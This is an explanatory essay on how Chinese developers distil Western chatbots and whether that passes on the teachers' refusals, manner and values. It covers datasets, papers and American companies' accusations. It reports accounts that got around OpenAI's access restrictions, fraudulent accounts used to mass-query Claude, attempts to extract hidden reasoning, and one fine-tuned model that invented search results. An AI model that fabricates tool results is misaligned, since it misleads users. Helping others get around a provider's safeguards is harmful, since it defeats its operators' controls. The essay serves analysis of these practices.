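# How Chinese AI models take on Western assistant behavior by training on Western model outputs

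## How training on another model's answers copies its behavior

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Chinese developers have trained chatbots on text generated by American models. They first used shared collections of ChatGPT conversations and later, according to American companies and agencies, queried the models on a large scale. Besides knowledge and skill, a student may pick up the teacher's manner, its habit of declining certain requests, its leanings on contested subjects and even its name. Here, alignment transfer means the passing of this trained behavior from teacher to student.

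Alignment transfer matters to a dispute over whether to publish alignment research, the study of how to make AI models behave as their developers intend. A government that wants obedient, censored chatbots could also use this research, so one could try to slow authoritarian censorship by not publishing it. The opposing argument is that Chinese models already pick up Western assistant behavior from text written by Western models, and a developer who trains on this text doesn't need to read the research. The strength of that argument depends partly on how the training changes a model.

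### From base model to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A base model is trained only to make these predictions, and much of its training text comes from web pages. It is an unreliable assistant because it may respond to a question with either an answer or a list of further questions, since web pages contain both.

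Developers turn a base model into an assistant, or instruct model, by supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with its base model GPT-3. For supervised fine-tuning, 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. For preference training, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to answers the contractors would probably prefer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

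The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. InstructGPT's behavior therefore came from a fairly small amount of extra training. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that this training aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to human values in general. Training another model on such a model's answers indirectly passes on that group's judgments.

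Supervised fine-tuning works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the answers. Lambert says in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that strong models now write better fine-tuning answers than most people can at scale, although leading laboratories still highly value human preference data.

### From matching probabilities to copying text

*KDFP* (2026) traces distillation to 2006, when Bucilă and colleagues used a large model to generate training data for a small one. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), in which the small model, or student, learns from all of the large model's probabilities and not only from its top answer. For example, an image classifier that recognizes a BMW also gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between them contains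 information about how the large model, or teacher, generalizes. Hinton and colleagues called these probabilities soft targets, and they raised a setting called temperature to flatten the distribution so that small values count for more in training. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the soft targets of a large network, which made 67.

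For language models, the equivalent is to train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, at every position in a text. This requires access to those probabilities and a tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens) that both models share. The strongest models are usually closed and offer neither, so the channel from teacher to student is "only textual", as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) puts it. *SODA* (2026) lists GPT-5 and Claude as examples of models that give outsiders only text.

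Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had already used text output to distill a machine translation model. They ran a large model over the training sentences, then trained a small model on the resulting translations exactly as if people had written them. Fine-tuning on text written by the teacher model is now the standard way to distill closed models, and it is what most people mean by distillation. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described it as one common way of making synthetic training data.

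Developers still use newer versions of the older form of distillation. Lambert lists several Chinese models trained this way, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek trained its own specialist models and used them as teachers for the final one. So the word "distillation" in a Chinese technical report doesn't by itself show that the teacher was an American model.

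### Why text is enough in principle

Let *x* be a prompt and *y* a complete answer, and let *q* and *p* be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that answer. Matching the teacher's probabilities means making this quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as small as possible:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ *q*(*y* | *x*) · log [ *q*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*) ]

The sum runs over every possible answer. It is zero when student and teacher agree completely and positive otherwise. An outsider cannot compute it for a closed model, because *q* is hidden. Training on text uses a different quantity, which needs only the student's probabilities:

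loss = − Σ log *p*(answer token | prompt, earlier tokens)

Here the sum runs over the tokens of the answers that the teacher wrote. For a single answer, the logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, so the loss is −log *p*(*y* | *x*). Suppose now that the answers are random draws from the teacher. Each answer *y* then turns up with frequency *q*(*y* | *x*), and the expected loss is

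− Σ *q*(*y* | *x*) · log *p*(*y* | *x*) = H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student)

H(teacher) is the teacher's entropy, −Σ *q* log *q*, which measures how much its answers vary. It does not depend on the student, so training the student cannot change it. Any change to the student that lowers the expected loss on the teacher's text therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount. The two objectives have the same minimum, and a developer can train toward it using only the teacher's text, without seeing its probabilities.

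Take a prompt that the teacher refuses 90% of the time and the student 20% of the time, and count only whether an answer is a refusal. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, the student's expected loss is

0.9 × (−log 0.2) + 0.1 × (−log 0.8) = 1.47 nats

The teacher's entropy accounts for 0.33 of this loss, and the divergence for the rest. The loss falls as training raises the student's refusal rate, reaching a minimum of 0.33 when the student refuses 90% of the time, as the teacher does. Above that rate the loss rises again, to 0.47 at 99%. Each training step adjusts the student in proportion to the gap between the two models' refusal rates, which starts at 0.7 and falls to zero. The student receives no rule about what to refuse and no reason for refusing.

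A student model that trains on a teacher's written refusals learns the wording as well as the decision to refuse. The probability of a particular refusal is the probability of refusing at all multiplied by the probability of those words given a refusal. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so it is the sum of one term for the decision and one for the wording.

A student model learns more slowly from a teacher's text than from its probabilities, though. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) proves how much more slowly for a fixed, finite set of prompts and answers. The student that best fits the text reproduces the frequencies in its sample, so if 87 of 100 answers to a prompt are refusals, it refuses 87% of the time. In the worst case, its error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of samples,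 so halving the error takes four times as much text. With the teacher's full probabilities, halving it takes only twice as many samples.

A few random draws from a teacher model can closely approximate training on its full probabilities. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues at Samsung Research, 2025) compared smaller substitutes for those probabilities. When the researchers drew about 12 different tokens at random from the teacher at each position, the resulting update to the student pointed within 4 degrees of the update from full distillation. When they kept the teacher's 12 most probable tokens instead, the angle was 58 degrees. Random draws match the teacher's probabilities on average, while keeping only the most probable tokens always skews them. Ordinary text from the teacher amounts to one draw per position, which is noisier than 12 but not skewed, as long as the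 tokens are sampled according to the teacher's probabilities.

Developers often select which of the teacher's outputs to train on. Kim and Rush, for example, kept only the output that their teacher scored highest. If a teacher usually refuses a request but sometimes answers it, this method would train the student to refuse every time, while deleting the refusals would train it never to refuse. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025) reports a milder form of this effect in small language models, where students of more selective teachers concentrated more on likely outputs and covered less of the full range. The student learns from the text the developer kept, so its behavior may differ from the teacher's.

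In Zhao and Zhu's setting, the student's behavior is arbitrary on prompts that were never put to the teacher. Real neural networks, however, do apply what they learn to new cases. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the examples they used to distill their digit classifier, and after one correction to its bias against that digit, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. But that student learned from the teacher's probabilities, and experiments are needed to show whether a chatbot's behavior carries over to new prompts as easily when the student learns from plain text.

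### Three uses of a teacher

A developer can use a teacher model to write answers, grade answers or write new tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling Claude, mentions all three uses. These uses differ a lot in how much of the teacher's behavior they can pass on.

A student model can learn any behavior that shows in the text of a teacher model's answers. Those answers seldom include the teacher's full reasoning, which companies usually hide from users, although the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes prompts that try to extract it. The brief also describes a variant in which a third model learns to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and the developer trains the student until the third model can no longer tell them apart. This method trains the student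 to write like the teacher without training it directly on the teacher's sentences.

When the teacher grades answers the student has written, it takes the place of the reward model or of the people whose rankings trained that model. The student can pick up the teacher's preferences this way, but it can't directly copy the teacher's name or stock phrases. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent, and describes the model's judgments as less noisy but more biased. If a grader consistently prefers cautious answers, for example, the student will become more cautious in general.

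A student model picks up the least of the teacher's behavior when the teacher only supplies new tasks. For example, the teacher writes a programming problem, the student attempts it many times, and an automatic test decides which attempts succeeded. Apart from the choice of topics, the student is exposed to hardly any of the teacher's behavior. The number of queries sent to an American model is therefore a poor guide to alignment transfer, unless one also knows what the queries were for.

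### Conduct and the method behind it

A student model might copy four kinds of behavior from its teacher. Manner covers phrasing, layout, length and habits such as hedging. Self-description is the name and maker a model gives for itself, and a student that gives another model's name as its own shows identity confusion. Refusals are answers that decline a request for safety or political reasons. These two kinds of refusal need separate treatment because a Chinese developer may want to keep one and replace the other. Values are the priorities and positions that appear in a model's responses to questions with no agreed answer.

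The training loss is a sum over tokens, so the teacher's manner, name and refusals do not get equal weight. Its manner is present in every answer. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* finds that a small student model has a "perplexity premium" on a frontier model's style, meaning part of its loss comes from unfamiliar ways of writing. The teacher's name comes up only when somebody asks for it, and a refusal only when somebody requests something the teacher would decline. A million answers to coding problems would be full of the teacher's manner but might contain almost no refusals.

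The method that produced InstructGPT's behavior consisted of the contractors and how OpenAI chose them, their demonstrations and rankings, the reward model, and the reinforcement learning settings. Claude's training method includes a written list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Lambert explains that a model criticizes and revises its own answers using these principles, then uses them to judge which of two answers is better. A student model trained on Claude's answers learns the resulting behavior without being given the principles or going through the procedure.

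Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar distinction when she classifies what AI companies have to protect. She places distillation under training data and training recipes under "algorithmic secrets", which researchers often take with them when they change jobs. The distinction matters in practice because a developer that copies a teacher model's behavior gets a model that tends to refuse what the teacher refused. To make it refuse something else, such as questions about a banned protest, the developer has to decide what it wants and obtain matching examples or judgments, even if the same teacher produces them.

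For any Chinese model, there are three questions to investigate: whether its developer trained on a Western model's outputs, which behaviors such training can copy, and which of them the released model picked up. Dataset documentation and company records help answer the first, controlled experiments the second, and tests of the released model the third. Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, a developer may have trained on a million American answers after filtering out every refusal. Another developer's model may call itself ChatGPT because of web contamination, which happens when ordinary web pages in the training data include text written by other models, even though nobody intended to distill them.

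## What Chinese datasets and papers say about using Western outputs

Chinese developers have disclosed some of their use of American models. In 2023, researchers who trained a chatbot on another model's answers usually named that model, and many also published the training data. Readers can use these papers and datasets to determine whether a given project trained on Western outputs. They can also see what the outputs were about, and therefore which of the Western model's behaviors the chatbot could have learned from them.

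### Alpaca, Vicuna and the GPT-4 data

*Towards Better Instruction Following Language Models for Chinese* (Ji, Gong and colleagues, 2023) compares the three American datasets that the Chinese projects of 2023 built on. Stanford researchers released one of them, Alpaca, in March 2023. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, with samples from a set of 175 example tasks and had it write new tasks and answer them. This method, called self-instruct, produced 52,000 examples, which they used to fine-tune LLaMA, a base model that Meta had shared with researchers.

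Vicuna's developers fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had published through ShareGPT, a browser extension and website for sharing chats. Unlike Alpaca's examples, which are single requests that a model made up, these conversations have several turns and contain real users' requests, including some that ChatGPT refused.

For the third dataset, researchers had GPT-4 answer 52,000 Alpaca-style prompts. The dataset included a Chinese portion from the start, for which ChatGPT translated the prompts and GPT-4 answered them in Chinese. The Chinese wording was therefore GPT-4's own rather than a translator's, so a student model could learn how GPT-4 hedges or declines in Chinese.

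### The Chinese datasets of 2023

Within two weeks of Alpaca's release, the Chinese property company Beike had its own version, called BELLE. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe how they translated Alpaca's seed tasks into Chinese and rewrote some that depended heavily on Western culture. They then gave the seeds to ChatGPT as examples and had it generate more tasks and write the answers.

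BELLE's developers later wanted conversations as well as single requests, so they had ChatGPT write both the user's and the assistant's turns. When ChatGPT chose the topics, it kept writing about weather queries and plane tickets, so the developers began supplying the first round of each conversation themselves. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists BELLE collections of up to 3.5 million examples and warns that ChatGPT constructed the dialogue sets "without rigorous validation".

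Other developers reused this material. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca project, described in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023), translated Alpaca's examples into Chinese and trained a LLaMA model with a larger Chinese vocabulary. *Chinese-Vicuna* (2025) merged BELLE data with Guanaco, a multilingual dataset of 534,530 samples that cost about $6,000 to generate. *Aurora* (2023) combined a translation of Alpaca, the Chinese GPT-4 data and ShareGPT conversations to teach Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, to chat in Chinese.

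A developer who downloads such a dataset trains on an American model's answers without querying that model. The American company therefore has no record of the training, and developers can keep training new models on the dataset long after somebody paid for the original queries.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai focused more directly on conduct when they built the chatbot MOSS. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write conversations in three categories: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic researchers had proposed these criteria for assistants in a 2021 paper. For a later version of MOSS, the Fudan team collected prompts from users of the earlier one, had ChatGPT's model answer them, and added more varied harmlessness data.

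Tsinghua University's UltraChat dataset consists of conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, one playing the user and the other answering. Their subjects range from general knowledge to creative writing and work on existing texts. Like BELLE's conversations, they contain no requests from real users, so they include a refusal only if the copy playing the user asked for something ChatGPT would decline.

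| Project | Teacher | Examples | Source of prompts | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BELLE (March 2023) | ChatGPT | 200,000 to 2 million | ChatGPT, from translated Alpaca seeds | Bloomz-7B1-mt |
| Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 from Alpaca, plus other data | Alpaca, in translation | LLaMA with added Chinese vocabulary |
| *Chinese-Vicuna* | ChatGPT for the BELLE part | nearly 700,000 | BELLE and Guanaco | LLaMA |
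| *Aurora* | text-davinci-003, GPT-4 and ChatGPT | about 173,000 | Alpaca and ShareGPT users | Mixtral-8x7B |
| MOSS | text-davinci-003, then ChatGPT | over 1 million for each version | Later version: users of the earlier one | Fudan's own 16-billion-parameter model |
| UltraChat | ChatGPT | about 1.5 million dialogues | ChatGPT in the role of the user | LLaMA |

In an April 2023 paper, BELLE developers Ji and colleagues compared LLaMA models fine-tuned on different data mixtures. They had ChatGPT score the models' answers to 1,000 Chinese prompts from 0 to 1. With mathematics and code excluded, a model trained on the Chinese translation of Alpaca scored 0.642, and one trained on GPT-4's Chinese answers scored 0.693. The researchers attribute the difference to data quality. But GPT-4 is a stronger teacher and also wrote directly in Chinese, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of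 these two changes.

Training on both Alpaca sets in English worked almost as well on the Chinese test as training on the Chinese versions, with scores of 0.659 and 0.679. Adding 500,000 BELLE examples to a mixture that included ShareGPT raised the score from 0.670 to 0.762, while ChatGPT itself scored 0.824. ChatGPT both supplied training data and graded the answers, so a high score may partly reflect resemblance to ChatGPT. Ji and colleagues also caution that BELLE's data resembled their test prompts. They noticed that their model tended to write longer answers, which they thought might come from the GPT-4 data or the multi-turn dialogues.

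In the March experiments, Ji and colleagues found that scores in mathematics and code improved with more data up to 1 million examples, then stayed flat, still far from satisfactory. They suspected that ChatGPT's answers in these subjects were poor or that the student model was too small. General assistant behavior was easier to obtain, with 200,000 examples enough for good scores in brainstorming and translation, although the base model may already have been able to translate.

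### UltraFeedback and a teacher's judgments

UltraFeedback, also from Tsinghua, uses GPT-4 as a grader. It contains about 64,000 prompts from existing datasets, each with four answers from a pool of 17 models that includes LLaMA chat models, ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 rated every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained its ratings.

A developer can turn the ratings into pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and train a reward model on them. Let *r* be the score that the reward model gives to an answer. The usual loss for one pair is

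loss = − log σ( *r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The loss is 0.69 when the reward model scores both answers equally, 0.13 when it scores the preferred answer two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores the rejected answer two points higher. Training to reduce this loss therefore pushes the reward model to rank answers as GPT-4 did. The developer can then train a chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, with GPT-4 replacing the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT.

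Training on GPT-4's ratings passes on its judgments even when GPT-4 wrote neither answer. Suppose a LLaMA model gives a confident wrong answer and another model admits that it isn't sure. If GPT-4 rates the admission higher for honesty, the student becomes more likely to admit uncertainty, even though no OpenAI model wrote the admission. The ratings also compare answers on a scale, so they can convey a preference that no single answer states. On subjects the 64,000 prompts don't cover, they can do this only if the reward model generalizes to those subjects.

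### From a shared conversation to a training example

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT which of two novels is better. The answer opens with "As an AI language model, I don't have personal preferences" and then compares the plots. The user likes the comparison and publishes the conversation as a web page through ShareGPT.

Vicuna's developers collected such pages, converted them to plain formatted text and removed low-quality ones. BELLE's developers followed the same cleaning procedure and kept only conversations in English and Chinese. They then cut long conversations into segments of at most 2,048 tokens, because their training setup could not take longer ones, and ended up with 120,009 segments. (Their paper gives the starting number as 8,300 conversations, which would mean more than 14 segments each. Vicuna's figure of 70,000 fits better.)

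The developers then add markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. In Vicuna's training, only the tokens of ChatGPT's turns count toward the loss. Because the disclaimer opens the answer, the student learns to produce it directly after a question asking for an opinion. The whole phrase adds 6.9 nats to the loss if the student gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and 0.7 if the probability is one in two. The disclaimer recurs in thousands of conversations, so the student has many more chances to learn it than the comparison of the novels, which is different each time.

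When ChatGPT writes the answers in a synthetic dataset, its stock phrases enter the data, and a developer has to remove them deliberately. BELLE's cleaning removed duplicates, checked the variety of words, and selected text partly by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. None of these steps targeted stock phrases, so a polite refusal can pass them all.

Some developers did filter for conduct. Vicuna's public cleaning code drops conversations that contain "OpenAI" or "ChatGPT". This removes many statements of the teacher's name, along with harmless conversations about the company, but it keeps the sentence about personal preferences, which contains neither word. An anonymous developer targeted refusals and disclaimers directly, releasing an edition of the ShareGPT data without conversations that contained "as an AI language model" or any of a long list of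 moralizing phrases. A second version also left out conversations containing "I'm sorry, but". For its 200,000-dialogue edition of UltraChat, the company Hugging Face removed dialogues in which the assistant said it had no emotions or opinions, because ChatGPT had said this even in reply to factual questions.

These filters all search for particular English strings, so they miss Chinese disclaimers, refusals in unusual words, and habits with no fixed wording, such as giving both sides of a dispute. A model trained on a filtered dataset can therefore still learn much of the teacher model's behavior.

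### From shared datasets to industry

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters story from November, draws on a review of over 300 sources from China, including research papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and official documents. It found that training on American outputs had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies developing software to automate the process and specialist workers preparing the training material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

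The Chinese government encourages distillation as a technique. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports it alongside other kinds of model training. But Reuters found no government document that instructs companies to distill American models.

In *O1 Replication Journey*, a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) wanted to copy the long reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models, which show users only a summary of it. As *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) explains, they prompted the smaller o1-mini to expand that summary. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on tens of thousands of these solutions. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini.

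Reuters describes a further experiment in the same paper, on whether mathematical training text changes a model's other behavior. The researchers picked about 5,000 of the answers, choosing ones in which the model reflected on its own work, and had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese. This gave 10,750 examples in two languages, on which they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They compared it with the original model:

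| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WildSafety (safe answers, %) | 92.0 | 86.5 |
| Flames (safe answers, %) | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Resistance to misleading prompts (%) | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Chinese factual questions (%) | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Experts' ratings of planning answers, Auto-J prompts (0–100) | 81.6 | 88.0 |

Each safety test had 200 questions, so the fine-tuned model gave 11 more unsafe answers than the original on WildSafety and 3 fewer on Flames. In the Flames example the researchers discuss, a user asks about keeping an electric bicycle in a corridor. The original model recommends locks, while the fine-tuned model first warns about fire. Some of the new factual errors occurred because the model wrote as if it had used a search engine and invented the results.

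Training only on mathematics thus changed how the model behaved in other areas, but this is weak evidence that it took on o1's values. Huang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on long solutions from another source. They attribute the gains to more careful, reflective thinking and the drop on WildSafety to the lack of safety examples. A developer could get both effects from any teacher model that writes similar solutions.

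Alibaba's *DistilQwen2.5* paper (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers general instructions. The researchers started from in-house data and public datasets, including a cleaned version of Alpaca. They used Qwen-max as the teacher model for Chinese text and GPT-4 and GPT-4o for other languages. The teachers wrote variations on existing instructions and answered them, reworded instructions and answers, checked facts, and selected the examples that seemed most informative and helpful. Through this selection, a teacher influences the dataset even when another model wrote the answer. A single example could start as a GPT-3.5 answer in 2023, be rewritten by GPT-4, and reach a Qwen student model two years after it was first written.

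The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They were trained first on this text and then on the token probabilities of larger Qwen models, which Alibaba could see in full. Most of the improvement came from the first stage. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.43 to 34.78 after the first stage and to 34.86 after the second. The pattern was much the same for the other sizes. Wang and colleagues do not separate GPT-4's contribution from Qwen-max's, so the figures can't show how much Alibaba needed the American models.

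In this project, Alibaba used its own model to process the Chinese text and American models for the rest. This matters for political conduct because, if other companies do the same, an American teacher model would have less direct influence on answers in Chinese than on those in English, though the BELLE results suggest that training in one language carries over to the other.

The third paper, *AgentConductor* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is about a much narrower skill. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan trained a model to organize a team of AI agents that solve programming problems together. GPT-4o wrote plans that give each agent a role and specify whose results it receives. A program checked the plans' format and discarded duplicates and plans too dense for the problem's difficulty. The remaining plans, together with second attempts after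 simulated failures and plans for easier problems, made up 4,500 examples for fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-Instruct-3B. The researchers then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding valid, economical plans and code that passed its tests.

This data can pass on very little of GPT-4o's behavior. A plan in a fixed format leaves no room for hedging or politeness, and nobody asks GPT-4o to discuss politics. During reinforcement learning, fixed rules and program tests determined the student model's rewards, so no American model judged its work. This paper and Alibaba's are very different cases for alignment transfer, although Reuters counts them as the same practice, which makes sense for a study of lost technical advantage.

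An earlier Reuters review, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), covers more than 80 papers and patents, many of which the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had compiled. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a text classifier intended for social media monitoring and content moderation. The classifier could be used for censorship, but it only sorts posts into categories, so it has no assistant manner to copy and no requests to refuse.

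Other military examples concern technical work. Researchers in a People's Liberation Army unit had GPT-3.5 summarize source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks. Several projects in the review use distillation to shrink models, such as an image-processing model for drones.

### How far the documents reach

When a paper names its teacher model and describes its data, there is little reason to doubt that the developers used that model. Details such as the exact model are less reliable, especially in secondhand accounts. Ji and colleagues name ChatGPT as the model that generated BELLE's data, while *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (2023) names text-davinci-003. Reuters identifies the Shanghai project's teacher as o1, but the paper's results table lists o1-mini. Either difference could matter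 to someone looking for a particular model's habits in a model trained on its outputs.

Less is known about commercial models. Huang and colleagues describe distillation as widespread but "often undisclosed", and they scored the openness of several attempts to reproduce OpenAI's o1. Moonshot AI's k0Math, Kunlun's Skywork O1 and DeepSeek-R1-Lite each got 0 of 14 points for documenting their data. These scores show only that outsiders couldn't tell where the data came from. Huang and colleagues present no evidence that the data for these three models came from OpenAI.

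Developers have reasons not to disclose that they train on Western outputs. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Even Huang and colleagues, who argue for openness, state in a footnote that their distillation was for research only and that they will not fully disclose it because of OpenAI's terms. Academic groups also benefit from publishing their methods in a way that companies selling chatbots do not. Published papers and datasets therefore probably overrepresent small research models and contain little information about the products most people use.

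Benchmark scores can't fill this gap. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington policy institute SCSP, tracks how Chinese models narrowed the distance to American ones on benchmarks, but notes that the scores cannot separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the distance narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. For the large commercial models, the main direct evidence that developers used Western outputs is what American companies say they found in their own logs, including covert querying.

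The documents fall into three rough groups by purpose. MOSS's harmlessness data and UltraFeedback's honesty ratings were meant to shape conduct. BELLE, UltraChat and Alibaba's 2025 project aimed at general helpfulness, but the teacher model's manner came with its answers whether or not the developers wanted it. The o1 and Meituan papers aimed at mathematics and programming. The clearest attempts to copy an assistant's conduct date from 2023, when Chinese developers had few good assistants of their own to learn from. Alibaba's use of Qwen-max for Chinese text suggests that by 2025 at least one large company no longer depended on an American teacher model for that work.

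## What American companies and agencies say they detected

A company that runs a closed model can log every request and answer. The logs record what customers asked for and how often, and may contain clues to who the customers were, but they don't record what customers did with the answers. American companies have used such logs since January 2025 to accuse Chinese developers of distillation, and US agencies have also made accusations. The companies and agencies have published counts, summaries and a few sample prompts, but not the logs.

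### OpenAI and DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 does. About a week later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sacks did not describe the evidence and that OpenAI declined to give details. OpenAI said only that companies in China and elsewhere constantly tried to distill American models, and that it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts and close the accounts responsible. OpenAI and Microsoft were still investigating whether DeepSeek had trained R1 this way.

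DeepSeek could not simply have collected o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI hid it from users. Nolan pointed out that o1's visible answers were also written step by step, which might have been enough to help train a rival, and that OpenAI would struggle to prove anything without DeepSeek's internal data. Some later accounts are firmer than the companies' statements at the time. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that wants stronger protection for American technology, OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed that DeepSeek had partially trained R1 on ChatGPT.

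DeepSeek answered the charge in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The denial covered only R1 and OpenAI's models, so it leaves open whether DeepSeek used other American models or trained later models differently.

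OpenAI raised the subject again in a February 12, 2026, memo to the House select committee on China, complaining that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work (Taipei Times, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report). Citing activity on its own platform, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically, according to the memo's text as quoted in Geo News' *Is DeepSeek distilling US models to train its own models?* In another passage, quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI more cautiously described evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts".

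These accounts of the memo focus on access. They don't include the number of exchanges or what DeepSeek's employees asked, so they can't show whether the answers would have taught a model mathematics or how to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's one point about behavior was that DeepSeek's chatbot had censored answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre, subjects that ChatGPT discusses. If DeepSeek did train on ChatGPT's answers, these political refusals must have come from another source, and the American text did not prevent DeepSeek from adding them.

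### Anthropic's counts of February 2026

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic published more detailed accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
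| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewrites of politically sensitive queries | Request metadata, traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools in multi-step tasks | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing checked against the company's public product plans |

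Anthropic says it identified all three companies with "high confidence", in some cases with help from other companies that saw the same actors on their own platforms. It recognized distillation by a pattern of tens of thousands of nearly identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It published an approximation of one such prompt, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". A normal customer might well send that prompt once, so the case for distillation depends on the repetition, which only Anthropic can see.

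The MiniMax case is the best documented of the three because Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. This is weak evidence by itself, since ordinary customers also switch to better models, but it is more convincing together with the volume of traffic and the match to MiniMax's product plans.

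Moonshot and MiniMax account for about 99% of the exchanges, and everything Anthropic lists for them is technical. Their models could have learned how Claude explains code or lays out an analysis, but the exchanges would have contained few refusals or positions on contested subjects. DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, and it is the only one in which Anthropic describes requests that bear directly on how a model should behave.

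### Claude as a grader

Anthropic reports that DeepSeek gave Claude "rubric-based grading tasks that made Claude function as a reward model". A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer.

In the method DeepSeek published for R1, called group relative policy optimization, the student writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's score is compared with the others:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

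Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. Suppose the student writes four equally good answers, two with a cautious remark at the end and two without. The grader gives 6.1 to the answers with the remark and 6.0 to the others. The average is 6.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 for the cautious answers and −1 for the others. The advantages would be the same if the scores differed by a full point.

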